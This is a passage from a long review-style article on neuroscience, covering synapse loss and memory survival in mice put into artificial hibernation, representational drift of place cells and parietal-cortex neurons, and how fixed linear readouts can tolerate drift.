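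Cooling can also remove synapses in mice, which do not hibernate. In *Perineuronal nets affect memory and learning after synapse withdrawal* (2022), researchers cooled mice to a core temperature of 16 to 18 °C for 45 minutes. The mice lost about 20 percent of the synapses in the sampled part of CA1, but a day later they had slightly more than before the cooling.

Natural torpor in mice seems to differ from artificial hibernation. *Torpor enhances synaptic strength and restores memory performance in a mouse model* (2021) reports that mice lost no synapses and their dendrites did not shrink after one bout of torpor and waking. The mice's memory of a place where they had received a shock improved, and their hippocampal synapses strengthened more readily. Low metabolism alone is therefore not enough to remove synapses from a mouse's hippocampus. The depth and duration of the cold may matter,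 since a mouse's natural torpor usually lasts only hours.

### Two days of artificial hibernation

In 2020, a team led by Takeshi Sakurai at the University of Tsukuba reported a way to put mice into a much longer state of this kind. The researchers activated a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates body temperature, which lowered the mice's temperature and metabolism for more than two days. The mice then woke unharmed, according to Scientific American. Experimenters can therefore choose when an animal hibernates and train it just beforehand.

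In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) used artificial hibernation to test whether a memory can survive a sudden loss of synapses. Kazumasa Tanaka, who runs a memory laboratory at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), led the work. Some mice learned to expect a mild shock in one box but not another. Others learned to find sugar pellets in a plus-shaped maze. The researchers then put mice into hibernation for 48 hours and compared them with mice that had slept and woken as usual. In a separate experiment, damage to the hippocampus after training abolished the fear memory, so the memory had not already shifted to the cortex.

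During hibernation, the firing of hippocampal neurons fell by about 70 percent. Electron microscopy showed that more than half of the synapses in the hippocampus had disappeared. The loss began within 30 minutes and exceeded half within a day, as Tanaka told Live Science in *Memory may not work how we thought, study of mice in artificial hibernation finds*. In ordinary turnover, half of the spines disappear over about a week, and new ones replace them during that time. Large and small spines were equally likely to disappear during hibernation, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026), although large spines normally last longer.

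After waking, the mice remembered both tasks as well as mice that had not hibernated, and did better in some tests. Ars Technica's *Putting mice into hibernation causes a major loss of synapses* (2026) reports that their place cells, which fire when the animal is at a particular spot, still fired at the same spots, and that a decoder could work out the mouse's position from this activity as accurately as before. The researchers also used calcium imaging to compare place cells across more than a week in mice with and without hibernation, because place cells drift over such intervals even in ordinary mice.

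If artificial hibernation strengthens fear memory, as natural torpor seems to, this benefit might hide some damage from the lost synapses. The intact maze memory and place codes make it less likely that this benefit fully explains the good performance.

According to a passage quoted in GEN's *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation*, many of the lost spines "reappeared at the same dendritic locations after recovery". The researchers imaged the same dendrites once before hibernation, once during it and twice afterwards. On a crowded CA1 dendrite, a new spine will often grow near an old site by luck, so they compared regrowth at old sites with the amount expected by chance.

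This finding also makes ordinary turnover harder to interpret. Some spines that vanish in ordinary turnover also return to the same place, and Rais and Wiegert saw this more often among transient spines that responded to CA3 than among those that did not. Attardo and colleagues treated CA1 turnover as a near-complete erasure of the wiring pattern and thought the same arrangement was unlikely to recur. But if some returning spines reconnect the same two neurons, counting each disappearance as a permanent loss overstates how much of the wiring changes. Light microscopy can't show whether they do, because it doesn't reveal which axon a returning spine touches.

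### Does a surviving core rebuild the rest?

Tanaka's group proposes that a small part of the memory's wiring survives hibernation and lets the brain restore the rest. To find it, they marked synapses between engram neurons, which were active while the mouse formed the memory. Their method, eGRASP, puts half of a fluorescent protein on the sending neuron and half on the receiving neuron, so a synapse glows only where the two halves meet. They then located the glowing synapses in electron-microscope images of the same tissue.

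Many of the marked synapses disappeared during hibernation, but two arrangements were more likely to survive. One was a cluster of synapses between engram neurons, close together on a dendrite and receiving signals from different axons. The other was the multi-synaptic bouton, a single axon terminal that contacts several spines, often on different neurons. Larger size did not explain why the spines in the clusters survived.

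Random loss would not produce this pattern. If hibernation removed half of all spines regardless of their position, only a quarter of the boutons that contact two spines would keep both, and clusters should break up too. Their preservation suggests that something protects these synapses. However, electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so the researchers had to compare different animals and could not follow individual clusters through hibernation.

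The main evidence that the clusters preserve the memory comes from another group of mice. The researchers kept these mice under long anesthesia and gave them a drug that prevents synapses from strengthening. Like the hibernating mice, they lost many synapses, but they also lost the clusters, and afterwards they did not remember. This fits the proposal and makes it less likely that the memory survived hibernation just because the hippocampus has more synapses than it needs.

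But the mice under anesthesia differed from the hibernating mice in several ways. The drug may have harmed the memory directly or prevented lost spines from growing back properly. The researchers also tested anesthesia without the drug, which helps separate the effects of the two treatments, but neither treatment removes the clusters without other effects. Yu-Ju Lin, the first author, told GEN that the team had found a correlation but had "not yet proven a causal link".

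Even if the clusters matter, they may not direct the rebuilding. Axons and dendrites remain in place during hibernation, even where the spines between them have gone. A spine that grows back at its old site will have many of the same axons within reach, and a surviving axon terminal could guide its growth. The old wiring might then return largely because the layout of the tissue favors it. In that case, the positions of two neurons' branches would hold part of the information needed to restore the connection between them.

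The memory might also have survived without much rebuilding. Suppose a neuron's input in each situation is the sum of many small, independent contributions of similar size, and half of them disappear at random. Across situations, the remaining input would still have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with the original. A population of such neurons could carry enough of the old pattern to guide behavior, especially if each neuron became more excitable to make up for its weaker input. Memory failed under anesthesia, which counts against this explanation, but the drug itself could have caused the failure.

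The timing of the memory tests leaves all these possibilities open. A hibernating mouse can't run a maze, so the researchers could test recall only after the mice woke, when spines had a chance to regrow. They showed that a memory can survive a period when half of the hippocampal synapses are missing, but not that a mouse can recall it during that period. Even this survival is hard to reconcile with the idea that every synapse strengthened by learning must persist.

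There is some independent reason to expect engram neurons to have special wiring, but researchers disagree about what it is. The review *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* (2021) describes an earlier eGRASP experiment in which fear conditioning made synapses from CA3 engram neurons to CA1 engram neurons larger and denser. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopy to reconstruct the same pathway in three dimensions after mice had learned an association. They found that engram neurons reached more partners through multi-synaptic boutons, whether or not those partners had been active during learning, and had no strong tendency to connect with one another.

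Uytiepo and colleagues' finding supports a role for these boutons in memory. It fits less easily with the emphasis on clusters that link engram neurons to each other, although a few such clusters could exist without a strong overall preference for those links. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Uytiepo and his colleague Anton Maximov co-wrote the hibernation study's preprint, which is listed on OIST's page on Kazumasa Tanaka. In another study of CA1, *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1*, Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that complex boutons of this kind became less common after fear conditioning. Both results could be true if engram neurons gain such boutons while CA1 as a whole loses them.

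Tanaka's group now hopes to manipulate the clusters directly. If researchers could destroy only the clusters during hibernation and the memory disappeared even though other spines grew back normally, this would be good evidence that the clusters are necessary. Blocking regrowth while sparing the clusters would test whether the memory also depends on rebuilding the lost synapses. If the mouse still remembered, the clusters and the other surviving synapses would be enough.

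## Place maps that change in an unchanged environment

Most spines in CA1 last only a week or two, so the activity of its neurons might also change over weeks. Many of these neurons are place cells. The area in which a place cell fires is its place field, and the fields of many cells together cover the environment like a map. Neuroscientists long assumed that this map stays the same in an unchanged environment. Early recordings seemed to support this, but they usually tracked a few dozen cells or fewer, for a week at most.

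### Ten sessions on the same track

Ziv and his colleagues at Stanford (2013) followed far more cells for much longer. They filmed calcium signals in CA1 with a microscope weighing less than 2 grams, which a mouse can carry on its head. Four mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84-centimeter track in ten sessions over 45 days, and the researchers tracked between 515 and 1,040 cells in each mouse.

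About 31 percent of the cells were active in each session, but which cells were active changed from session to session. More than half of all the cells were active in only one or two sessions, and fewer than 3 percent were active in all ten. A cell active in one session had about a 60 percent chance of being active in a session five days later, and about a 40 percent chance 30 days later. The overlap between sets of place cells was smaller, at about 25 percent after five days and 15 percent after 30.

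Cells that had a place field on both days usually had it in nearly the same spot. The median shift was 3.5 centimeters, which is small compared with the typical field width of 24 centimeters. Given the turnover of CA1 spines, these fields seem to have outlasted many of the connections that produced them.

Some of the turnover in place cells is probably measurement noise. The early calcium sensor missed most isolated spikes, and on average a place cell showed activity on only 17 percent of the mouse's passes. A cell could therefore pass the statistical test for a place field one day and fail it the next without having changed. But noise alone can't explain why the overlap fell from 25 to 15 percent as the interval grew. Even 15 percent is more than the roughly 6 percent expected if each day's place cells were drawn at random, since about a fifth of the active cells had place fields, or about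 6 percent of all the cells tracked (0.31 × 0.20).

Ziv and his colleagues then tested whether the remaining overlap was enough to locate the mouse. They fitted a decoder to one day's activity and used it to estimate the mouse's position on other days. Even 30 days later, the median error was no more than about 13 centimeters. The decoder worked because the recurring cells had kept their fields, although only about ten such cells per mouse remained by then. The same percentage of all CA1 cells would probably be thousands.

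However, the researchers gave the decoder only cells that had place fields on both days. A brain area that receives input from CA1 can't select its inputs this way, because it has no information about which cells will recur. *Drift and stability in memory-related activity of hippocampal neurons*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that position decoders worked well within a session but failed on other days. The success of a fixed readout may therefore depend on which cells it uses.

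### Changes in behavior that look like drift

A track may smell different to a mouse from one week to the next even if it looks the same to the experimenter. The mouse may also run faster or pay less attention over time. Either kind of change could make a stable map appear to drift.

Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, examined whether changes in behaviour could account for some apparent drift, using large-scale recordings from mice watching visual stimuli. An animal's state, such as how alert it is or whether it is running, strongly affects how its neurons respond. Suppose a neuron fires 5 spikes to an image when the mouse is still and 10 when it is running. If the mouse runs on 20 percent of trials in the first week and 80 percent in the fourth, the neuron's average response rises from 6 spikes to 9. A researcher who records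 only the image and the response will mistake this change in the mouse's behaviour for a change in the neural code.

The way people look at pictures also changes gradually. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who viewed photographs in six sessions over about three weeks, with some photographs repeated in every session. The more sessions separated two viewings of a photograph, the more the viewer's pattern of fixations differed. People also looked at a smaller part of a photograph as it was repeated.

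To test whether such small shifts in gaze could produce drift, Yuan and colleagues dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had not looked at and fed the result to an artificial network modeled on the primate visual system. In all four layers they examined, the network's activity differed more between sessions that were further apart, even though its weights never changed. This makes behavior a plausible source of drift in the visual cortex, where researchers have found drift mostly in responses to movies and natural images and much less in responses to simple gratings. But Yuan and colleagues did not record brain activity, so they could not estimate how much of the drift in real neurons comes from gaze.

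The best hippocampal evidence for the objection comes from flying bats. Liberti, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *A stable hippocampal code in freely flying bats*, imaged CA1 in seven Egyptian fruit bats as they flew around a room to collect puréed fruit. Each bat settled on its own routes and repeated them very precisely. These routes accounted for 73 percent of all flights. Of 562 cells, 88 percent fired at consistent points along a route, and most kept this tuning over days and weeks, often even when the bat had not flown the route for several days.

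The bats' tuning did change slightly. The correlation between a cell's activity on different days fell by about 0.02 per day, and cells varied more on the routes the bats flew less consistently. Liberti and colleagues simulated cells with fixed fields and moved them along the bats' real flight paths. The simulated cells seemed to drift much as the real ones did, although the researchers describe the match only as qualitative.

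In another experiment with two of the bats, the researchers switched the lights off for 20 minutes in the middle of each session. The place maps appeared to change in the dark, as an earlier study had reported, but the bats also flew different routes. When the researchers compared only flights along the same route, the cells were as stable between light and dark as they were within either condition.

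Part of this stability could come from how Liberti and colleagues selected cells. To avoid mistaking tracking failures for drift, they excluded cells that they could not clearly identify in at least two sessions. This would also exclude cells that really were active in only one session, and many of the cells in Ziv's mice were active in just one or two. But selection is unlikely to be the main explanation, because in a separate manual check of 1,038 clearly visible cells, 97.4 percent were also visible in the neighboring session.

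### Testing mice in a fixed virtual world

If unnoticed changes cause the drift in mice, removing those changes should remove the drift. Climer, Dombeck and colleagues (2025) tested this with virtual reality in *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*. According to Live Science's *Memories aren't static in the brain*, mice ran on a treadmill surrounded by screens, through a virtual maze that was identical every time. A cone over the nose delivered the same scent in every session, and white noise masked other sounds. The researchers could also limit comparisons to runs in which a mouse moved at the same speed.

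The place maps still drifted, and differences in the environment or the mouse's behavior had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. Daniel Dombeck, the senior author, told Live Science that he had been "sure we were going to reduce this representational drift". Only about 5 to 10 percent of the recorded cells fired consistently in every session. *Increased excitatory synapse size in hippocampal place cells compared to silent cells*, from another laboratory, also reports drift over six days in a fixed virtual corridor, although the proportions of active cells and place cells stayed constant.

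University of Illinois' *Map-making neurons change even in familiar settings, study finds* describes an experiment that controlled the sights, smells and running speeds that critics had suspected of causing the changes. Its claim that the set-up controlled "every possible environmental variable" is probably too strong, and a treadmill and a nose cone can't hold a mouse's attention or motivation constant. Evidence from the cortex also suggests that changes in movement don't cause drift. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, researchers measured each mouse's position, speed and acceleration and the forces it applied to a robotic headstage. If changes in movement caused the drift, it should have been greatest at the points in the maze where movement changed most, but it was about the same everywhere.

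Liberti and colleagues predicted that other species would also have stable place codes once researchers compared sufficiently similar behavior. The virtual-reality result counts against this prediction for mice. Liberti and colleagues also suggested that mice may have less stable codes than bats or rats, which fits both sets of results. Unnoticed differences in behavior can exaggerate drift, and they may account for most of the little drift in bats, but they don't seem to be the main cause of drift in mouse CA1.

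The best predictor of a cell's stability in the virtual maze was its excitability, or how readily it fires in response to input. More excitable cells drifted less. This may be because an excitable cell can lose some of its inputs and still reach the threshold for firing. It could also be that cells that fire a lot are easier to measure and so look more stable. Ziv and his colleagues had found no relation between a cell's activity and the number of sessions it recurred in, but their sensor was less sensitive. A role for excitability would also fit the model in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*.

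### What makes the map change faster or slower

Drift could depend on how much time passes or on what the animal does in that time. To separate the two, Khatib, Ratzon and colleagues had mice run on two similar, familiar tracks for different durations (*Experience, not time, determines representational drift in the hippocampus*, 2022). The place code drifted more for the track on which the mice spent more time, regardless of how many days had passed. With experience, the number of place cells fell and the cells carried more information about position. Some of this change may therefore have been continued learning that made the map more efficient, rather than drift in the strict sense.

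Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Time and experience differentially affect distinct aspects*, found that how strongly cells fired changed with the passage of time, whereas where they fired changed with experience. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an earlier experiment that also linked firing rates to time. Mankin and colleagues recorded rats' place cells in eight ten-minute sessions over about two days. Firing rates in CA1 moved steadily away from those of the first session, and rates in CA3 changed less.

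The relative effects of time and practice may differ in other parts of the brain. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, mice that had mastered a task either performed it every day for a week or went a week without it. The code in their prefrontal cortex changed by the same small amount in both cases, so time seems to matter more than practice there.

In *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024) put mice in an unfamiliar environment for an hour after each visit to a familiar track, and drift on the familiar track slowed down. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that drift happens because new memories overwrite parts of old ones, since new experiences elsewhere should then speed it up. The researchers suggest that each memory occupies its own region in the space of possible activity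 patterns, and that the regions around it limit how far it can drift.

In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2025) changed the rate of drift without changing what the mice experienced. The dentate gyrus influences CA1 by way of CA3, and its main neurons, the granule cells, are thought to help an animal distinguish similar experiences. When the researchers inhibited these cells while mice ran through familiar virtual environments, drift in CA1 fell markedly.

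An earlier version of the paper, *Complementary regulation of memory flexibility and stabilization by dentate gyrus granule cells*, describes experiments using engineered receptors that let a drug quiet one type of cell. Inhibiting granule cells made maps more stable in familiar environments but not in new ones. Inhibiting mossy cells, another type of neuron in the dentate gyrus, made maps less stable in new environments but not in familiar ones.

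At least some of the drift in CA1 therefore comes from its inputs, not just from turnover of CA1's own synapses. GoodSmith and colleagues also say that the dentate gyrus actively controls drift. But inhibiting the granule cells would also reduce drift if they were merely an unsteady source of input, so the experiment doesn't show that the changes serve a purpose.

They also found that most of the drift happened around the transitions between episodes rather than building up steadily during each one. This would conflict with Khatib and colleagues' result if drift in that experiment depended mainly on minutes spent on the track. It would fit if drift depended mainly on the number of visits, and van der Veldt and colleagues do describe the experiment as showing that repeated exposure sped up drift.

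### Does drift record when things happened?

Several of these researchers think drift is useful. If the pattern of active cells changes gradually, two visits to the same place leave different traces in memory, so an animal could tell the visits apart. Events close together in time would activate many of the same cells, which might link the events in memory even if they happened in different places.

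Rubin, Geva and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, looked for signs that hippocampal activity records when events happened. Five mice visited one track in the morning and another in the afternoon, every other day for two weeks. The tracks differed in shape, floor texture, smell and the flavor of the water reward. The mice trained on both tracks for more than a week before imaging began, so that early learning would not affect the results.

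The two tracks evoked clearly different patterns of activity, but the patterns changed together. Activity on the first track resembled activity on the second more closely when the two visits were close in time. A decoder could usually identify which of the eight days a trial came from, and it did better than chance (12.5 percent) even with one second of activity. By combining data from both tracks, the researchers could order the sessions without error.

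This shows that CA1 activity contains information about time, as any gradually changing activity would, but not that the mouse uses it. To show that it does, researchers would need to alter the drift and find that the mouse then confuses events from different days or fails to link events from the same day. The dentate gyrus experiment provides a way to do this.

It is also unclear what the timestamp measures. One of the published reviews of *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory* points out that the experiment did not separate elapsed time from the experiences that filled it. The later work by Geva and colleagues suggests a partial answer. Firing rates that change with time could provide a date common to different places, while place fields that change with experience could distinguish visits to the same place. Elyasaf and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile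 with the timestamp idea, because their mice had more new experiences to tell apart but their maps changed less.

A timestamp also works only if drift happens at a suitable speed. In simulations from *Drift of neural ensembles driven by slow fluctuations of intrinsic excitability*, a decoder could put past events in order only if activity on consecutive days remained similar. Without fluctuations in excitability, there was no drift for the decoder to use, and when the fluctuations were very large, each day's pattern was unrelated to the last.

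*The intrinsic time tracker* cites related evidence from a 2015 study in which people recalled events from the past month. Activity patterns in the front part of the hippocampus were less alike for events that were further apart in time. Dombeck expects this kind of drift in memories of particular events but thinks the brain may store learned movements differently.

### Telling places apart as the map drifts

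Even useful drift would be a problem if it made the maps of different places too similar. Keinath, Mosser and Brandon (2022), in *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift*, tested for this with six boxes of slightly different shapes, two familiar and four intermediate between them. They recorded CA1 in five mice for 32 days, placing each mouse in one box per day. Because the boxes were similar, their maps partly overlapped, so the researchers could see whether the maps became more or less alike over time.

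Maps of the same box grew less alike over the weeks. Keinath and colleagues plotted each session as a point on a plane, placing sessions with similar maps close together. The points shifted in one direction with the shape of the box and in another with time. The angle between these two directions was between 85 and 100 degrees in the five mice, so drift was nearly perpendicular to the differences between boxes. The maps of the two familiar boxes drifted in directions within 25 degrees of each other.

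Suppose three neurons respond to one box with strengths (4, 0, 1) and to a second box with (0, 4, 1). A readout that subtracts the second neuron's response from the first's gives 4 for the first box and −4 for the second. If drift adds 5 to the third neuron's response in both boxes, the maps change a great deal, but the readout still gives 4 and −4 because the drift lies in a null direction of that readout.

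The real data looked somewhat like this. The researchers identified the box used in one session by finding the best match among maps from a six-day period, and the method remained accurate even when the session and that period were at least 19 days apart. The best match weakened over time but was usually still correct. *Representational drift in hippocampal CA1 is geometrically preserved* (Sylte, 2026), a conference poster, reports a similar result.

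The relations between the maps were not perfectly constant, because the two familiar boxes became easier to tell apart over the month, perhaps as the mice learned. The McGill University team also cautions that the result may hold only for similar environments. The experiment tested whether a fixed readout could identify the box, which is much easier than finding the mouse's exact position inside it. However, some areas that receive hippocampal signals seem to have steadier codes. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite the lateral septum as an example.

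Running back and forth on a track or wandering around a box requires little memory, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether behavior that depends on the map stays stable. In *Single-Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave mice more to remember by training them in a maze with 17 decision points along a route of almost 9 meters. As the mice learned the maze, their share of correct decisions rose from 51 to 97 percent.

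Place fields appeared and disappeared throughout, though the map as a whole became more stable. A field that was active in one session was more likely to be active in the next, and 352 fields in four mice stayed active for at least 40 days. That is an average of 88 per mouse, a few percent of the roughly 2,800 fields a mouse had in a typical session. The mice may have relied on these long-lived fields to find their way, or they may no longer have needed the hippocampus for such a familiar route.

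## Parietal cortex during a well-learned maze task

The posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what an animal sees into a plan for movement, is a better place than the hippocampus to test how behavior survives drift, because a mouse may not need its hippocampus for a familiar route. In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed parietal neurons for weeks in mice that had already mastered a maze, and showed that mice need this area to do the task.

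### The same neurons for weeks

Each mouse ran on a ball in front of a curved screen that showed a virtual T-shaped maze. The walls along the first half of the 4.5-meter route were either black or white, and those along the second half were striped gray on every trial. The mouse received a drop of sweetened milk if it turned right at the end after black walls or left after white walls.

Training took four to eight weeks. The researchers then imaged one patch of parietal cortex in each of five mice almost daily for three to eight weeks, recording 100 to 300 neurons a day. The mice's accuracy stayed above 90 percent for weeks, according to the 2019 review by Rule and colleagues. Performance was already near perfect in the first few trials of each day, so the mice don't seem to have forgotten the task overnight and relearned it.

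On any one day, individual neurons fired briefly at particular points in the maze, and their firing peaks together covered the whole route. A similar sequence appeared every day, but different neurons made it up. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, a 2020 reanalysis of the same recordings by Rule, Loback and colleagues, found that 60 percent of the neurons strongly tuned to location changed their tuning over two weeks, and 80 percent did over 30 days. Most often a neuron lost or gained a peak, and less often its peak moved. Gains balanced losses, so the share of neurons with a peak stayed about the same.

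The neurons that carried information about which way to turn also changed from day to day. About 29 percent of the active neurons distinguished black-wall trials from white-wall trials on a given day, but only about 2 percent of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them.

To check whether changes in behavior explained the drift, Driscoll and colleagues fitted a statistical model each day to predict each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, the wall color, running speed and rewards. If only the mouse's behavior had changed, a model fitted on an earlier day would still have predicted the neuron's activity, but over a few weeks most models failed. Only about 7 percent of the neurons kept a consistent relation to the task and the mouse's behavior over intervals of 10 to 20 days. An unmeasured factor, such as the mouse's mental state, could have contributed, but only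 if its relation to the measured behavior changed between days.

The other main worry was that cells might have been mismatched across days. The software found the cells in each day's recording separately, without assuming they were in the same place as the day before, and then proposed matches from their positions and surroundings. The researchers checked every match by eye and left out a cell on any day when they were unsure of it. They also measured how much change noise alone would produce by comparing odd and even trials within one session. In that comparison, 83 percent of peaks were consistent, so noise could account for some of the apparent change but not for its growth over weeks.

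The small number of neurons that switched from preferring one type of trial to preferring the other also suggests that the software rarely confused one cell with another. Fewer than 5 percent switched, compared with 45 to 50 percent when the researchers deliberately shuffled the cells' identities.

Heiney, Józsa and colleagues (2026), in *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift*, reanalyzed the recordings and found that a neuron's tuning tended to last longer if the information it carried overlapped more with that of other neurons. They suggest that such neurons respond to features that matter in many tasks.

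### Whether the mice need this area

In four other mice, Driscoll and colleagues used light to activate inhibitory neurons in the parietal cortex, which silenced the excitatory neurons around them. During silencing, accuracy fell from about 85 percent to just above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The effect was similar weeks after the mice had finished learning, so no other brain area had taken over the task from the parietal cortex.

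Silencing the area only in the first half of the route, when the colored walls were visible, caused much of this impairment. Silencing it in the second half had no significant effect. The light used for silencing may also have disturbed neighboring areas, and a sudden loss of input can disrupt areas that would otherwise work normally.

A later study from the same laboratory supports the result but shows that it depends on the task and on the animal's previous experience. Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, silenced the parietal cortex in mice running a similar maze. When the cue stayed visible until the turn, the mice still chose correctly 90 percent of the time. When it disappeared partway, as in the 2017 experiment, they chose correctly 55 percent of the time. Mice that had first learned a harder version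 also did badly on the easy one when the area was silenced. Two mice can therefore behave alike while relying on different parts of the brain. However, there is good evidence that mice need the parietal cortex for the task that Driscoll and colleagues used.

The mice needed this area for part of the route, so its drift is harder to dismiss than drift in an area they could do without. They could still have relied on the few stable neurons. Driscoll and colleagues tested this by comparing how well the 20 most consistent and the 20 least consistent neurons predicted the turn. The most consistent neurons predicted it well, and continued to over days, but only near the end of the route, where silencing the area had little effect. For most of the route, including the part where the mice needed the area, the least consistent neurons were more informative, even with a decoder fitted several days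 earlier. Recordings of a few hundred cells can't rule out a stable group elsewhere in the area, but the stable cells in this sample seem unlikely to store the rule.

The drifting neurons also took part in new learning. Two of the mice learned two more wall patterns, each with its own correct turn. The neurons that responded to the new patterns were more likely than randomly chosen neurons to have responded to the familiar ones in the previous ten days. Day-to-day drift was no faster than before, and the mice still performed well on the old patterns.

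### Null directions and what a fixed readout can recover

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

Estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is a neuron's activity and w is its weight. A single downstream neuron could do something close to this, using its synaptic strengths as the weights.

If two neurons each have a weight of 1, the output is the sum of their firing rates. On the first day the rates are 3 and 1, so the output is 4.

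- If the rates move to (1, 3), the output is still 4. Both neurons have changed, but the changes of −2 and +2 cancel. This is a change in a null direction.
- If the rates move to (3, 3), the output rises to 6.

The second change is also partly null. It adds (0, 2) to the original rates, which equals (1, 1) plus (−1, 1). Adding (1, 1) raises the output by 2, and adding (−1, 1) has no effect on it. Any drift can be split this way, and only the part along the weights changes the output.

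With two neurons and one output, there is a single null direction, along which activity can change without affecting the output. With 100 neurons there are 99 independent null directions, and on average only 1 percent of the squared length of a random change lies along the readout weights. That small part can still add up over many days, and a useful readout has to be right at every point in the maze, not just for one pattern of activity.

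Driscoll and colleagues found that a readout of the choice between left and right, fitted on one day, did better than chance for more than a week, though its accuracy declined. It kept working because neurons mostly gained or lost a preference for one side and seldom switched sides. A switch harms the readout more than a neuron falling silent, because the neuron then pushes the weighted sum toward the wrong choice instead of adding nothing to it.

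In their reanalysis, Rule and colleagues tested the readout on a harder task, tracking the mouse's position, speed and heading from moment to moment. When they fitted new weights each day, the average error in position was 47 centimeters, compared with about 1.5 meters for guessing. Weights fitted on one day were less accurate the further the test day was from it.

The researchers then looked for a single set of readout weights that would work every day. In four mice, over 7 to 15 days, this fixed readout was only slightly less accurate than one refitted each day. When the researchers simulated neurons that drifted at random, with the rate of drift and the noise matched to the real data, a fixed readout lost accuracy faster than it did with the real neurons. Real drift therefore seems to be more orderly than a random walk. In three of the four mice, the simulation matched the data if drift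 was confined to between 14 and 26 directions, roughly a fifth of those available.

Most of this drift lay outside the directions that carry information about position. Rule and colleagues scored the overlap so that 0 was the level expected by chance and 1 was perfect alignment. Drift scored 0.15 on average against the directions that code for position, while random drift would rarely exceed 0.07. The observed drift scored higher, at 0.36, against the directions in which activity already varied from trial to trial, so a readout that copes with ordinary noise should also cope with much of the drift. Because some drift still affects the directions that code for position, any fixed readout would eventually fail, and Rule and colleagues expect the code to reconfigure entirely over months.

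Small adjustments to the weights were enough to compensate for the drift. When the researchers let the weights change by about 12 to 25 percent per session, the readout became about as accurate as one fitted afresh each day. They also tried a simple learning rule that compares each estimate with the mouse's true position and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With changes of about 10 percent a day, this rule came close to the accuracy of the best fixed readout. On the simulated random drift, it had to change the weights by 93 percent a day to match its accuracy on the real data. Larger populations need less adjustment because each synapse matters less. When the researchers pooled 1,238 neurons from different mice, less than 4 percent a day was enough.

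The way individual neurons drift may also make the drift easier for a readout to track. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, estimate that about 74 percent of the tuning changes in these recordings were sudden jumps. Jumps are easier for a self-correcting readout to distinguish from noise than gradual shifts are.

These analyses show that simple sums and modest changes in weights can extract stable information about the task from a drifting population. They don't show that the brain extracts it that way, because nobody recorded the neurons that receive the parietal signals. The researchers also chose the fixed weights using recordings from every day, including later ones that a brain area would not have in advance. Past reliability was a poor guide to which neurons would stay useful, and no more than 1 percent of the neurons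 consistently ranked among the most informative tenth.

The learning rule used the mouse's true position, but a downstream area would need a substitute, which rewards might partly provide. The mice received a reward after every correct turn, as noted in the 2019 review, so each day's practice could have kept the readout up to date. The experiment did not test how long the skill would have lasted without practice.

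### Drift in several areas at once

A downstream area usually receives signals from several others. If these drifted independently, the downstream area would have to track each one separately. The 2019 review proposed that when one area's code changes, connected areas adjust to it, so their codes drift together and still match. In the simplest case, a second neuron takes over a signal from the first while downstream synaptic weight shifts from the first to the second, so the output stays the same. The review suggested that a mismatch between an area's expected and actual input could guide these adjustments.

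*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) provides some evidence that areas drift together. The researchers imaged more than 110,000 neurons in six mice over 47 days, covering visual, motor, somatosensory (touch) and retrosplenial cortex (important for navigation). The mice walked around a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that carried the microscope, so the researchers could record several areas at once.

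In all four areas, activity at a given point in the maze became less similar across sessions at nearly the same rate, with a time constant of nine to ten sessions, or about a month. Unconnected areas could also change at similar rates, so the researchers tested for coordination by fitting a smooth curve to each area's decline and comparing the departures from it. When visual cortex changed more than its curve predicted between two sessions, for example, motor cortex usually did too. The correlation between areas averaged 0.66 and was positive in all 33 comparisons. The average was still 0.49 after the researchers adjusted for changes in the mice's movements and left out the first three sessions.

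The code's geometry, meaning how similar the activity patterns for different places in the maze were to one another, was also stable, with a correlation of 0.96 across sessions. If all of a downstream area's inputs changed together in this way, the area might be able to adjust its weights with a shared correction.

The coordination could simply reflect recording conditions or the mouse's state. One microscope imaged every area, so poor image quality in a session would have made all of them seem to change at once. Unusual drowsiness could have had the same effect. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out such shared influences. They also moved the reward from the left side to the right after the tenth session, which may have affected all four areas. And because the arm kept the mice on a set path, there was little behavior that drift could have disrupted.

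Even if the coordination is real, the correlation only compares how much each area changed between two sessions, and two areas could change by the same amount and still end up with codes that no longer match. To find out whether one area's changes compensate for another's, researchers would need to record a drifting population together with the neurons that receive its output, as Micou and O'Leary recommend.

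## Odor codes that drift while learned responses to odors remain

In the parietal experiment, daily practice could have kept a readout up to date. Fear of an odor allows a stricter test, because a mouse can learn it in one session, go more than two weeks without smelling the odor, and still retreat the next time it smells it. An aversion also resembles a value more than a rule about which way to turn does.

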